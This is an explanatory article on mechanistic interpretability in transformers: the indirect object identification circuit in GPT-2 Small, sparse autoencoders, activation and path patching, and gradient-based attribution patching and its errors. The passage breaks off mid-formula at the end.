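# Automated search for the components of a transformer where a task's features are active

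## What is a cross-section, and why must it be searched for?

A language model predicts the next word through thousands of small computations, and a given fact about the prompt, such as which person a sentence is about, matters in only some of them. Researchers call the places where such a fact is active and passes from one part of the model to another a cross-section. They first found these places by hand, for one task in one small model. More recently, they have written programs that score every connection in a model and return the ones that seem to carry the fact. Both approaches belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's outputs by how its parts work.

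### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The softmax function converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation between input and output as a running sum. At each token position, the model holds one vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token, and each layer adds to it.

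Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which some authors call a feedforward network. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the position it writes to, and a key vector and a value vector from the stream at that position and at every earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results and applies a softmax, which yields weights that add up to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by one more matrix. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head reads from, while the values carry the information it moves. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

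Every component adds its output to the stream. For a layer with twelve heads and an incoming vector x, leaving out normalisation, the update is

y = x + h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₂, and then x′ = y + m(y),

where h₁ to h₁₂ are the outputs of the heads and m is the MLP block. The last vector in the stream is thus the embedding plus the output of every head and every MLP block. Apart from a final normalisation step, the logits are a sum too, with one term for each component. A component can affect the answer directly, through its own term, or indirectly, by changing what later components read.

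This additive structure lets researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are components, and an edge connects one component's output to the input of a later one. Because each component reads a sum that contains all earlier outputs, an edge runs from every component to everything downstream of it. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has twelve layers of twelve attention heads. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts 158 nodes in it: 144 attention heads, twelve MLP blocks, the token input and the logits. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. They could also use single neurons, but the graph would be far larger.

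### A worked case: indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues traced a circuit for the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which much later work on circuits uses as a test case. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". John, the name that occurs twice, is the subject (S), and Mary is the indirect object (IO).

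*SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as a set of prompts fully described by a list of attributes, together with the right output for each prompt. An attribute is a property that can vary by itself. For IOI, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses three attributes: the IO name, the S name, and Pos, which records whether the IO name comes first or second in the opening clause. Swapping Pos alone gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to", and the answer stays the same. Pairs of prompts that differ in a single attribute make it possible to ask where in the model that attribute is active.

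Both teams measure the model's performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". The softmax divides both names' scores by the same total, so the difference is also the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, which beat the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Plain accuracy is lower and depends on the templates. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for the same model, while Makelov and colleagues report about 91% and note that a third word can outrank both names. The logit difference also registers small shifts that do not change the model's answer, so it can reveal a component with a steady but minor role.

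The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Its main line runs as follows.

1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write into the stream that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before.
2. Induction heads produce the same signal by another route. Previous-token heads have already copied "John" onto the word after it ("went"); at the second "John", the induction heads find that word and so point to the first occurrence.
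3. S-inhibition heads, four of them in layers 7 and 8, act at the final "to". They read the signal from the second "John" and write into the queries of the name movers, which lowers the attention those heads pay to John.
4. Name mover heads, three of them in layers 9 and 10, also act at the final "to". They attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.

The other two classes are negative name movers, which push against the right answer, and backup name movers, which take over the copying when the ordinary name movers are disabled. Ablating every head outside the circuit, by replacing its output with an average, leaves the logit difference at 87% of its full value. This account covers only heads. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP blocks in their main experiments, and when they removed every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.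 A program that doesn't find exactly these 26 heads is therefore not necessarily wrong.

### Features, and the tool for finding them

The IOI account describes heads that "write a signal" into the stream. Researchers usually take such a signal to be a feature, a direction in activation space that stands for a value of an attribute or for some other concept. On this view, the output of an S-inhibition head is approximately the sum of a vector for "the repeated name is John", a vector for "the repeated name came second", and a constant. This view assumes the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, language models arrange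 the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because one example satisfies it.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a stated model, location, feature and dataset. In one of their cases, a small transformer was trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers applied to its activations distinguished black stones from white ones with 62 to 75% accuracy. When they instead distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A statement that a model "represents the subject linearly" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the location.

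When nobody knows the features in advance, the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns without labels to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions. Given an activation a, it computes coefficients f = ReLU(E(a − b) + c), where E is a learned matrix, b and c are learned vectors, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as â = Df + b, where the columns of the matrix D are the candidate features. Training minimises the squared error between a and â plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. D has many more columns than the activation has dimensions because a model can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, if few features are active at once, a single layer can hold exponentially many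 relative to its number of neurons, in a form that later layers can easily read.

### Two uses of the word

Makelov and colleagues introduced the talk of cross-sections into the evaluation of SAEs. They wanted to check SAE features against a supervised feature dictionary, a set of directions computed with the help of attribute labels, and for that they needed to know which activations to examine. They took the answer from the known circuit. Their cross-sections are groups of heads at successive stages of it:

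| Cross-section | Token position | Information it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of duplicate-token and induction heads | second "John" | S, Pos |
| Values of S-inhibition heads | second "John" | S, Pos |
| Outputs of S-inhibition heads | final "to" | S, Pos |
| Queries and keys of name movers and their backups | final "to" for the queries, the names for the keys | S and Pos in the queries; IO and S names in the keys |
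| Outputs of name movers and their backups | final "to" | IO |

Each row is a cross-section in the ordinary sense, a slice through the circuit whose heads carry the signal in parallel. Makelov and colleagues edit all the activations in a slice at once, because changing only one of the four S-inhibition heads would give the name movers conflicting signals.

Venhoff and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any place in the model's graph where a feature that matters to the task is active. In practice, each cross-section is an edge. They take pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and, for every edge from a head's output to a later head's query, key or value, estimate how much the logit difference would change if that edge carried the activation from the other prompt. The edges with the largest average estimates are the cross-sections for that attribute. These edges can lie at different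 stages of the computation, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to have mapped the circuit beforehand.

The score does not quite match this definition, because it measures an effect on the output rather than whether a feature is active somewhere. Venhoff and colleagues infer one from the other, writing that a large score indicates that the feature is present in the upstream head's output and that the downstream head processes it. Whether that inference holds depends on a distinction that interpretability researchers have had to draw many times.

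### Present at a site, or used there

A site is a component, or a point in the residual stream, at a given token position. An attribute is decodable at a site if a simple classifier, called a probe, can learn to predict the attribute's value from the activations there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are learned, and ŷ is the predicted value. High accuracy means the information is present in a form the probe can extract.

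The model uses the attribute at that site if changing only the information about it there changes what downstream components do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that is "merely represented" from information that enters the computation, and recommends changing the information selectively to tell which it is. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, similarly distinguishes the information that is present from the information that is used.

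In a transformer, a feature can easily remain readable where it is no longer used, because the residual stream keeps whatever a component has added unless something later cancels it. For example, a name that an early head wrote at one position may stay readable there many layers after the last component that uses it.

The IOI circuit provides an example. According to Makelov and colleagues, duplicate-token heads write both the identity of the repeated name and its position. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with their outputs on other prompts. When the repeated name was in a different position in those prompts, the swap lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as tampering with the S-inhibition heads did. When the name was different but in the same position, the swap had less than 8% of that effect. If both descriptions are right,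 the duplicate-token heads write both attributes, but the rest of the circuit relies almost entirely on position.

### How many places there are to look

GPT-2 Small has 28,512 candidate edges between attention heads. An edge must run from an earlier layer to a later one, and the model's twelve layers form 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 such pairs. Each pair of layers has 12 × 12 = 144 combinations of an earlier head with a later head, and the earlier head's output can enter the later head's query, key or value. The total is therefore 66 × 144 × 3. Khadka, whose graph also includes the MLP blocks, the token input and the logits, counts roughly 32,000 edges.

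Neither figure counts token positions separately. The example sentence about Mary and John has fourteen tokens, each with its own residual stream, so a search that treats positions separately must cover fourteen times as many head-to-head edges, or 399,168. Very few of these edges should matter. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit, counted at the positions where they act, make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

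Wang and colleagues found their circuit by working backwards from the logits. At each stage they tested which heads influenced the ones they had already identified, then studied attention patterns and designed further experiments to establish what the new heads did. The result covers one task in one model and does not carry over easily to others. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, the next model up, they again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names. Even in GPT-2 Small, the circuit was incomplete. Makelov and colleagues later found the IO name in the queries of one name mover, where it lowers attention to the right answer, although the original account does not place it there. Few other behaviours have circuits found by hand; Khadka names induction, the "greater-than" comparison of years and the completion of Python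 docstrings.

A researcher could skip the search by fixing a site in advance. RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues (2024) for methods that separate features, always intervenes on the residual stream at the entity's last token. Venhoff and colleagues object that a fixed site may miss information spread over several tokens or layers. Their objection seems right for IOI, where the decisive signal about John forms at his second mention and takes effect at the final "to".

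### What the answer is for

The most immediate use is training and testing SAEs. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs at all the locations of the IOI circuit, including the queries, keys and values of its heads. Venhoff and colleagues consider this infeasible for large models, where each additional SAE requires compute and tuning. Location matters just as much for testing. A common test replaces activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checks whether the model still performs the task. At a site that plays no part in the task, a poor SAE would pass this test as easily as a good one.

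Probing also requires choosing which components to examine. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, describes the usual routine, which is to train probes on many candidate layers or heads, rank these by how well the attribute can be read from them, and then intervene on the best to test whether the model relies on them.

The check by intervention matters most for steering a model, which means changing its behaviour by changing its activations. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) traces how a transformer represents the expertise it infers in its conversation partner. Probes detected this attribute most accurately at layer 8, but intervening there had no effect on the output, so a researcher who chose the steering layer by probe accuracy would have chosen one where steering fails. The same change in activations recovered most of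 the effect when made past the midpoint of the network. The result comes from a single model and 28 synthetic base conversations, so the particular layers may not generalise.

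## How does activation patching show which components carry a task's information?

Activation patching is the standard way to test whether a model uses an attribute at a site. Researchers copy an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and check whether the answer changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation as other names for the technique, and notes that "causal tracing" sometimes means one particular variant.

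### One experiment from start to finish

Take the IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" as the clean prompt. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt whose right answer is "John". Both have the same number of tokens, so every site in one run has a counterpart in the other. With invented numbers, the experiment goes like this:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations. The logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is 3.0.
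2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt. The same difference is now −1.0, because the model favours "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one site with the stored clean one. The model recomputes everything downstream of that site. The difference comes out at 2.0.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the result as follows:

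recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75.

A score of 0 means that the patch did not change the logit difference, and a score of 1 means that it restored the full clean logit difference. Scores can also fall outside this range. For example, a patched difference of −1.4 would give a score of −0.1. We would expect a negative score like this from a head that pushes against the right answer.

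The researcher repeats the third step at every site, averages the scores over many pairs of prompts, and plots them by layer and token position. In GPT-2 Small, with a fourteen-token prompt, patching the residual stream at each layer and position takes 12 × 14 = 168 patched runs per pair, and patching each head at each position takes 144 × 14 = 2,016. Because patching takes so many runs, researchers now often estimate the scores from gradients instead.

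Two corners of the residual-stream map score exactly 1 whatever the circuit is. The prompts differ only in the second name, so restoring the stream at that position before the first layer turns the corrupted run into the clean one. Restoring it at the final "to" after the last layer has the same effect on the score, because the model computes its next-word logits from that vector alone. The informative part of the map is where the high scores move from the second name to the final "to". If Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit is right, much of this shift should happen in layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads read from the second name and write at "to".

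### Two directions

The experiment above copies clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run is noising (neither term implies random noise). Denoising tests whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether they are necessary to maintain it, and the two tests can give completely different results.

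Suppose component C determines the output and reads from components A and B. In an AND arrangement, C gives the right answer only if both A and B carry clean information. Denoising A or B alone doesn't restore the answer, because the other is still corrupted. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising reveals all three components, while denoising reveals only C. In an OR arrangement, C gives the right answer if either A or B carries clean information, so denoising either one restores the answer. Noising either one alone has no effect, because the other still supplies clean information, so a researcher who only used noising would conclude that neither A nor B matters. Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND structures where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where several heads do the same job, as with the backup name movers in the IOI circuit.

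Their toy example for locating cross-sections is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer turns the combination into the answer. The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising shows that both words, the head and the neuron are all necessary, but denoising the neuron alone restores the answer. The neuron's clean activation already contains the result of everything upstream, so a high denoising score at a late site does not show which earlier components produced the information.

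Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that a successful denoising patch identifies a cross-section of the circuit, while a successful noising patch identifies members of the circuit. A cross-section is a set of activations whose clean values together suffice for the behaviour. This definition is close to that of Makelov and colleagues' slices, and it explains why patching one head of a slice can give a weak result even when the whole slice is decisive.

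### What to put in a component's place

Noising is one form of ablation, and the forms differ in what they remove. A head's output along some direction might be 11 when the repeated name came first and 9 when it came second.

- Zero ablation sets the output to 0. It removes the position of the name, but also the constant 10 that the head writes on every prompt.
- Mean ablation sets the output to 10. It removes what varies and keeps what is constant.
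- Resample ablation replaces the output with its value on another prompt. If the name came second in that prompt, the 11 becomes a 9, and later components receive a definite but wrong signal.

Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant, so they used mean ablation instead. Averaging over IOI prompts would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the circuit needs. They therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "Alice and Bob … Carol", and took a separate average for each sentence template to keep each token's grammatical role the same.

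Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching between matched prompts over zero or mean ablation in most situations. Patching this way lets the researcher change one property while holding the others fixed, and it tends to keep the activations closer to those the model produces in ordinary use. When an intervention pushes the model into a state that no real prompt produces, performance may drop because the state is unusual rather than because the information under study was lost.

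### Patching one edge

Patching a component changes what every later component reads from it. Path patching changes only what a chosen component reads, and so measures an edge. Take a toy model with two components: A doubles its input, and B triples what it reads, which is the input plus A's output. The model's output is the sum of the input, A's output and B's output. With a clean input of 1, that is 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. With a corrupted input of 0, everything is 0. The three possible noising experiments on A give:

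| Where A's corrupted value goes | Output | Drop from 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 | 8 |
| Only into B | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 6 |
| Only into the final sum | 1 + 0 + 9 = 10 | 2 |

Most of A's effect passes through B, which patching A as a whole could not have shown. The effects of the two edges add up exactly to A's total effect because the components in this example are linear, but in a real transformer the effects of separate edges generally do not add up exactly.

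In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extend the method from single edges to any set of paths. They rewrite the model so that every path has its own copy of the input. The toy model becomes x₀ + A(x₁) + B(x₂ + A(x₃)), and corrupting x₃ alone tests the path through A and then B. To test a hypothesis about which paths matter, they corrupt all the others and compare the change in output with the change from corrupting every path.

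In the usual account of induction heads, these heads rely on a previous-token head. In a test on a two-layer model without MLP blocks, the paths in this account explained 28.2% of the effect that the induction heads had on the model's loss. Adding paths in which other first-layer heads process a token at its own position raised the figure to 48.6%, so the usual account was incomplete even in this very small model.

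### From tracing facts to tracing a circuit by hand

The causal tracing of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, was an influential early use of patching on language models. They wanted to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as which city the Space Needle is in. For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). They then restored one clean state at a time and measured the probability of the right answer.

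Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP blocks at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring an early state lost its effect when they kept the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts while the model processes the subject's last token. They then edited facts by changing the weights of one such block, though researchers later disputed whether the tracing justifies that choice of block.

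Wang and colleagues introduced path patching later the same year to find the IOI circuit. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits, using activations from the three-name prompts. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counted from 0) caused a large drop in the logit difference, so they called these heads name movers. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 caused a large rise, so they called these negative name movers. Next they patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching paths into the values of the S-inhibition heads identified four more heads, and patching paths into the keys of two of those identified the previous-token heads.

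Each step produced a list of scores, and the researchers decided how to use it. Wang and colleagues searched only the name movers' queries. They left out the values because these seemed merely to copy the names, and the keys because they judged them unlikely to hold much task information, given how early the indirect object comes in the sentence. They divided the four heads that feed the S-inhibition heads into duplicate-token and induction heads by looking at where each one attends. They took the eight heads with the strongest effect as the backup name movers.

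They also designed separate experiments to test what each class of heads does. To check that name movers copy names, for example, they passed name tokens through each head's value and output matrices and counted how often the same name was among the top five predictions. This happened more than 95% of the time for name movers, against less than 20% for an average head. They left out some planned checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time.

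One of the researchers' own tests suggests that their circuit is incomplete. If a circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave the two performing similarly. This held for heads chosen at random and for whole classes of heads. But when a greedy search picked heads to maximize the gap in performance between the two, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. This is another reason to be cautious about scoring automated searches by how many of the 26 heads they recover.

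### The corrupted prompt defines what is located

Patching locates components that handle the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of". The swap can reveal components that process the person, but not those that establish that the answer is a country, since they do the same thing in both runs. For the IOI sentence, the choices include:

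| Corrupted prompt | Right answer | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and Tom …, Tom gave a book to | Mary | S name |
| When John and Mary …, John gave a book to | Mary | order of the names (Pos) |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave a book to | John | IO and S names |
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave a book to | John | IO and S names, and Pos |
| When Alice and Bob …, Carol gave a book to | none | all names, and the repetition |

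In the swaps by Wang and colleagues, the duplicate-token and induction heads look central to the task when only the order changes, but almost irrelevant when only the names change.

The recovery formula is unsuitable for the order-only prompt. The right answer is still "Mary", so the clean and corrupted logit differences are nearly equal and the formula would divide by almost zero. Yet the patch lowers the logit difference, because S-inhibition outputs taken from the reversed prompt carry a position that does not fit the rest of the sentence. They steer the name movers away from the first name, which in the clean prompt is Mary. In such cases the researcher has to report the change in logit difference itself.

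Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of corruption affects which heads are detected. They patched each head in GPT-2 Small over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted the prompts by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they instead replaced the two names in the opening clause with random ones, they detected all three name movers and both negative name movers, but no S-inhibition heads.

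Judging by the circuit, this probably happens because clean S-inhibition outputs can direct the name movers to the first name in the sentence but can't restore "Mary" if that name is now "Alice". Zhang and Nanda advise trying several corruptions when a prompt has more than one key token. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt while exploring, to narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

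### Noise, metrics and windows

Zhang and Nanda also tested whether earlier results depended on the methods used to get them. They first compared the random noise used in causal tracing with swapping the key tokens for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers. Swapping tokens produced a far weaker peak, and across their settings the noise peak was two to five times as high.

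On IOI, with probability as the measure, noise and swapped tokens each detected six of the 13 heads in the classes examined, but not the same six. Noise sometimes gives more concentrated results, but on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the results from swapped tokens were up to four times as concentrated.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name movers give the indirect object 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise on the second "John", they give the two names 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads recovered the full effect after a token swap (1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. They recommend swapping tokens wherever suitable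 pairs exist.

The choice of metric also affected the results. On the factual prompts with swapped tokens, the last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference. Meng and colleagues' emphasis on the last subject token therefore depends partly on their choice of probability as the metric.

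Probability depends on the logits in a strongly nonlinear way. Adding 2 to the right answer's logit raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.1% to only about 0.7%. Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. After the swap of the second name, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022, which missed the detection threshold, although it was detected using the logit difference.

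The logit difference is also flawed because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, it can rise when the wrong answer becomes less likely. In the worked example, a patch that broke the model and left both names with equal logits would give a difference of 0 and a recovery of (0 + 1) / 4 = 0.25. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this metric most when metrics disagree, but advise computing several and looking at the two answers' logits separately.

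Finally, Zhang and Nanda examined restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at once, as Meng and colleagues had done. They compared the effect of restoring a whole window with the sum of the effects of restoring each of its layers alone. In the original settings, which corrupt the input with noise and measure the change in probability, the window's peak effect was 1.40 times the sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or the window may keep corrupted information from entering between them. Either way, a window's high score measures the effect of the whole window, not of the layer at its centre.

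### Patching in recent studies

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last token of a string. The models had to infer the rule from four worked examples in the prompt. Some models were trained on both rules equally often throughout, while others were trained mostly on one rule at first. In an initial test on the unevenly trained models, mean ablation of the second attention layer cut accuracy on copying the first token to 2.06% but left accuracy on copying the last at 99.1%.

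They then made corrupted prompts by changing the answers in the worked examples to fit the other rule, so that only the rule differed, and denoised one input at a time. In the evenly trained models, restoring the input to the second layer's attention keys recovered both tasks completely. In the unevenly trained ones, restoring the key input mainly recovered copying the first token, while restoring the MLP block's input mainly recovered copying the last.

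Bruijns and colleagues use the same recovery formula with accuracy instead of the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using accuracy for exploration, because a component that helps without changing the answer scores zero. Using accuracy is less of a problem here than it would be in a natural task, since the models scored at least 98% on clean prompts and at most 4% on corrupted ones, but it could still have missed small contributions.

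Random noise is also still used, with more safeguards. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) disturbed single activations in small networks that solve mazes and Sudoku puzzles, to see how far the disturbance spread. They calibrated the noise to reduce the model's prediction at a test position by about 30%, and compared each result with the chance level for neighbourhoods of the same size. In one maze-solving network, 58% of the resulting change (95% confidence interval 56.7% to 59.4%, from 50 mazes) stayed within one step of the disturbed cell along the path, compared with 2.6% expected by chance.

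## How do gradients replace thousands of patching runs, and when are they wrong?

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every site or edge it tests. In 2023, Neel Nanda proposed using gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches at once, which he called attribution patching. It has become a standard first step in automated searches because the number of runs does not grow with the number of edges. The estimates are often good enough to identify the components that matter, but some are wrong by a factor of four or more. Researchers have proposed several ways to correct them.

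### A straight-line estimate

Take one component and write a for its activation on the clean prompt and a′ for its activation on the corrupted one. Let M(a) be the logit difference as a function of that activation alone, while the rest of the clean prompt stays the same. Noising the component measures M(a′) − M(a) exactly. The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which M changes when each entry of a changes very slightly. Attribution patching assumes that this rate holds all the way from a to a′:

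M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a).

This is the first-order Taylor expansion of M around the clean activation. Suppose a head's output has only two entries, and corrupting the prompt changes it from (2, 1) to (0, 2). If the gradient is (0.5, −0.3), the estimated change in the logit difference is (−2 × 0.5) + (1 × −0.3) = −1.3.

Backpropagation removes the need for a separate patching run per component, because one backward pass computes the gradient of the logit difference with respect to every activation in the model. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give the changes in activation. Each component's estimate is then the dot product of its gradient and its change in activation.

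In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) apply the same estimate to edges and call the method edge attribution patching (EAP). An edge's score is the change in the upstream component's output times the gradient at the downstream component's input. They average the scores over many pairs of prompts, rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top k as the circuit.

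The toy model used above for path patching shows why one backward pass is enough. Corrupting component A changes its output by −2. Component B triples its input, so the gradient there is 3, while the gradient at the final sum is 1. The edge from A to B therefore scores −2 × 3 = −6, and the edge from A to the final sum scores −2 × 1 = −2. Both scores match the exact patching results because this model is linear. All edges into B share one gradient because B's input is a sum, and a small change in any term changes the sum by the same amount.

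In GPT-2 Small, the 144 heads have 144 outputs and 432 query, key and value inputs. The activation changes at the outputs and the gradients at the inputs are enough to score all 28,512 edges between heads.

Venhoff and colleagues average over 250 pairs of prompts for each attribute. Patching every edge exactly on every pair would take 28,512 × 250, or about 7.1 million patched runs. Their gradient method, which takes gradients on both prompts, needs 500 forward and 500 backward passes. If a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, the gradient method uses roughly 4,750 times less compute. If each position in a fourteen-token prompt were treated separately, exact patching would need nearly 100 million runs, while the gradient method would need the same 1,000 passes.

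### How well the estimates match exact patching

Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching's estimates with the effects measured by activation patching on a small transformer that completes Python docstrings. The match was weak, with an R² of 0.27, where 1 would be perfect linear agreement. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, which they take to mean that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

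To find out why the gradient estimate for one edge was so inaccurate, Syed and colleagues gradually moved the edge's activation from its clean to its corrupted value. The logit difference rose less and less steeply along the way, so its initial slope overstated the total change. The other outliers they examined followed the same pattern, and all of them were edges from the model's embeddings. They suggest that this happens because a weighted average of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model.

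Despite these errors, EAP's top edges recovered known circuits about as well as a slower search that measures edge effects by patching. On IOI, only six edges outside the known circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. The signs also made sense, since corrupting edges from name movers mostly lowered the estimated logit difference and corrupting edges from negative name movers mostly raised it. A search can work with inaccurate scores as long as the important edges still rank near the top.

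### When the slope changes along the way

The estimate can fail when M is nonlinear. For example, suppose M(a) = max(0, a), the clean activation is 3 and the corrupted one is −1. The true change is 0 − 3 = −3. The slope at 3 is 1, so attribution patching predicts −4 × 1 = −4, as if M kept falling below zero. The table also gives the results when the two activations are swapped.

| Method | From 3 to −1 | From −1 to 3 |
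|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | −3 | 3 |
| Gradient at the clean activation | −4 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted activation | 0 | 4 |
| Average of the two gradients | −2 | 2 |
| Average gradient along the whole path | −3 | 3 |

The estimate of 0 in the last column is the more serious error for a search, because a component with a score of 0 never gets onto the list of candidates for exact patching. An overestimate puts a component on that list, where exact patching can correct the score.

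Attention can cause the same problem. Suppose a head splits its attention between two names, and x is the difference between their attention scores before the softmax. The first name then receives a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is 0.998 at x = 6. If corruption moves x to −6, the weight falls to 0.002, a change of −0.995. But the softmax is almost flat at x = 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates a change of only −12 × 0.0025 = −0.03. Researchers call this saturation. Attribution patching can therefore miss a query or key input because the head put almost all its attention on one name in the clean prompt.

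Some metrics, such as KL divergence, have zero slope for every edge at the clean run. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the unpatched model's. It is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the clean run is at its minimum, where every gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific metrics, such as the logit difference.

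### Averaging several gradients

The repair that needs the least compute averages the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs. This clean-corrupt average is exact for a single activation if the slope changes at a constant rate, but it can be wrong when the slope changes abruptly, as the table shows. Venhoff and colleagues chose it because it had performed about as well as finer methods in earlier tests where the two prompts differed only in a small, specific way.

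Sundararajan and colleagues developed integrated gradients to find which parts of an input matter. The method averages the gradient along the straight line between the two activations. In the max(0, a) example, the slope is 1 for three quarters of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.75, and −4 × 0.75 gives the right answer, −3.

In practice, researchers approximate this average with a few points. Five evenly spaced points give −3.2 if they include the clean end but not the corrupted one, and −2.4 if they include the corrupted end but not the clean one.

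Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combine this idea with EAP in a method called EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in different proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients at the downstream input. For an edge from component u to input v, the score is

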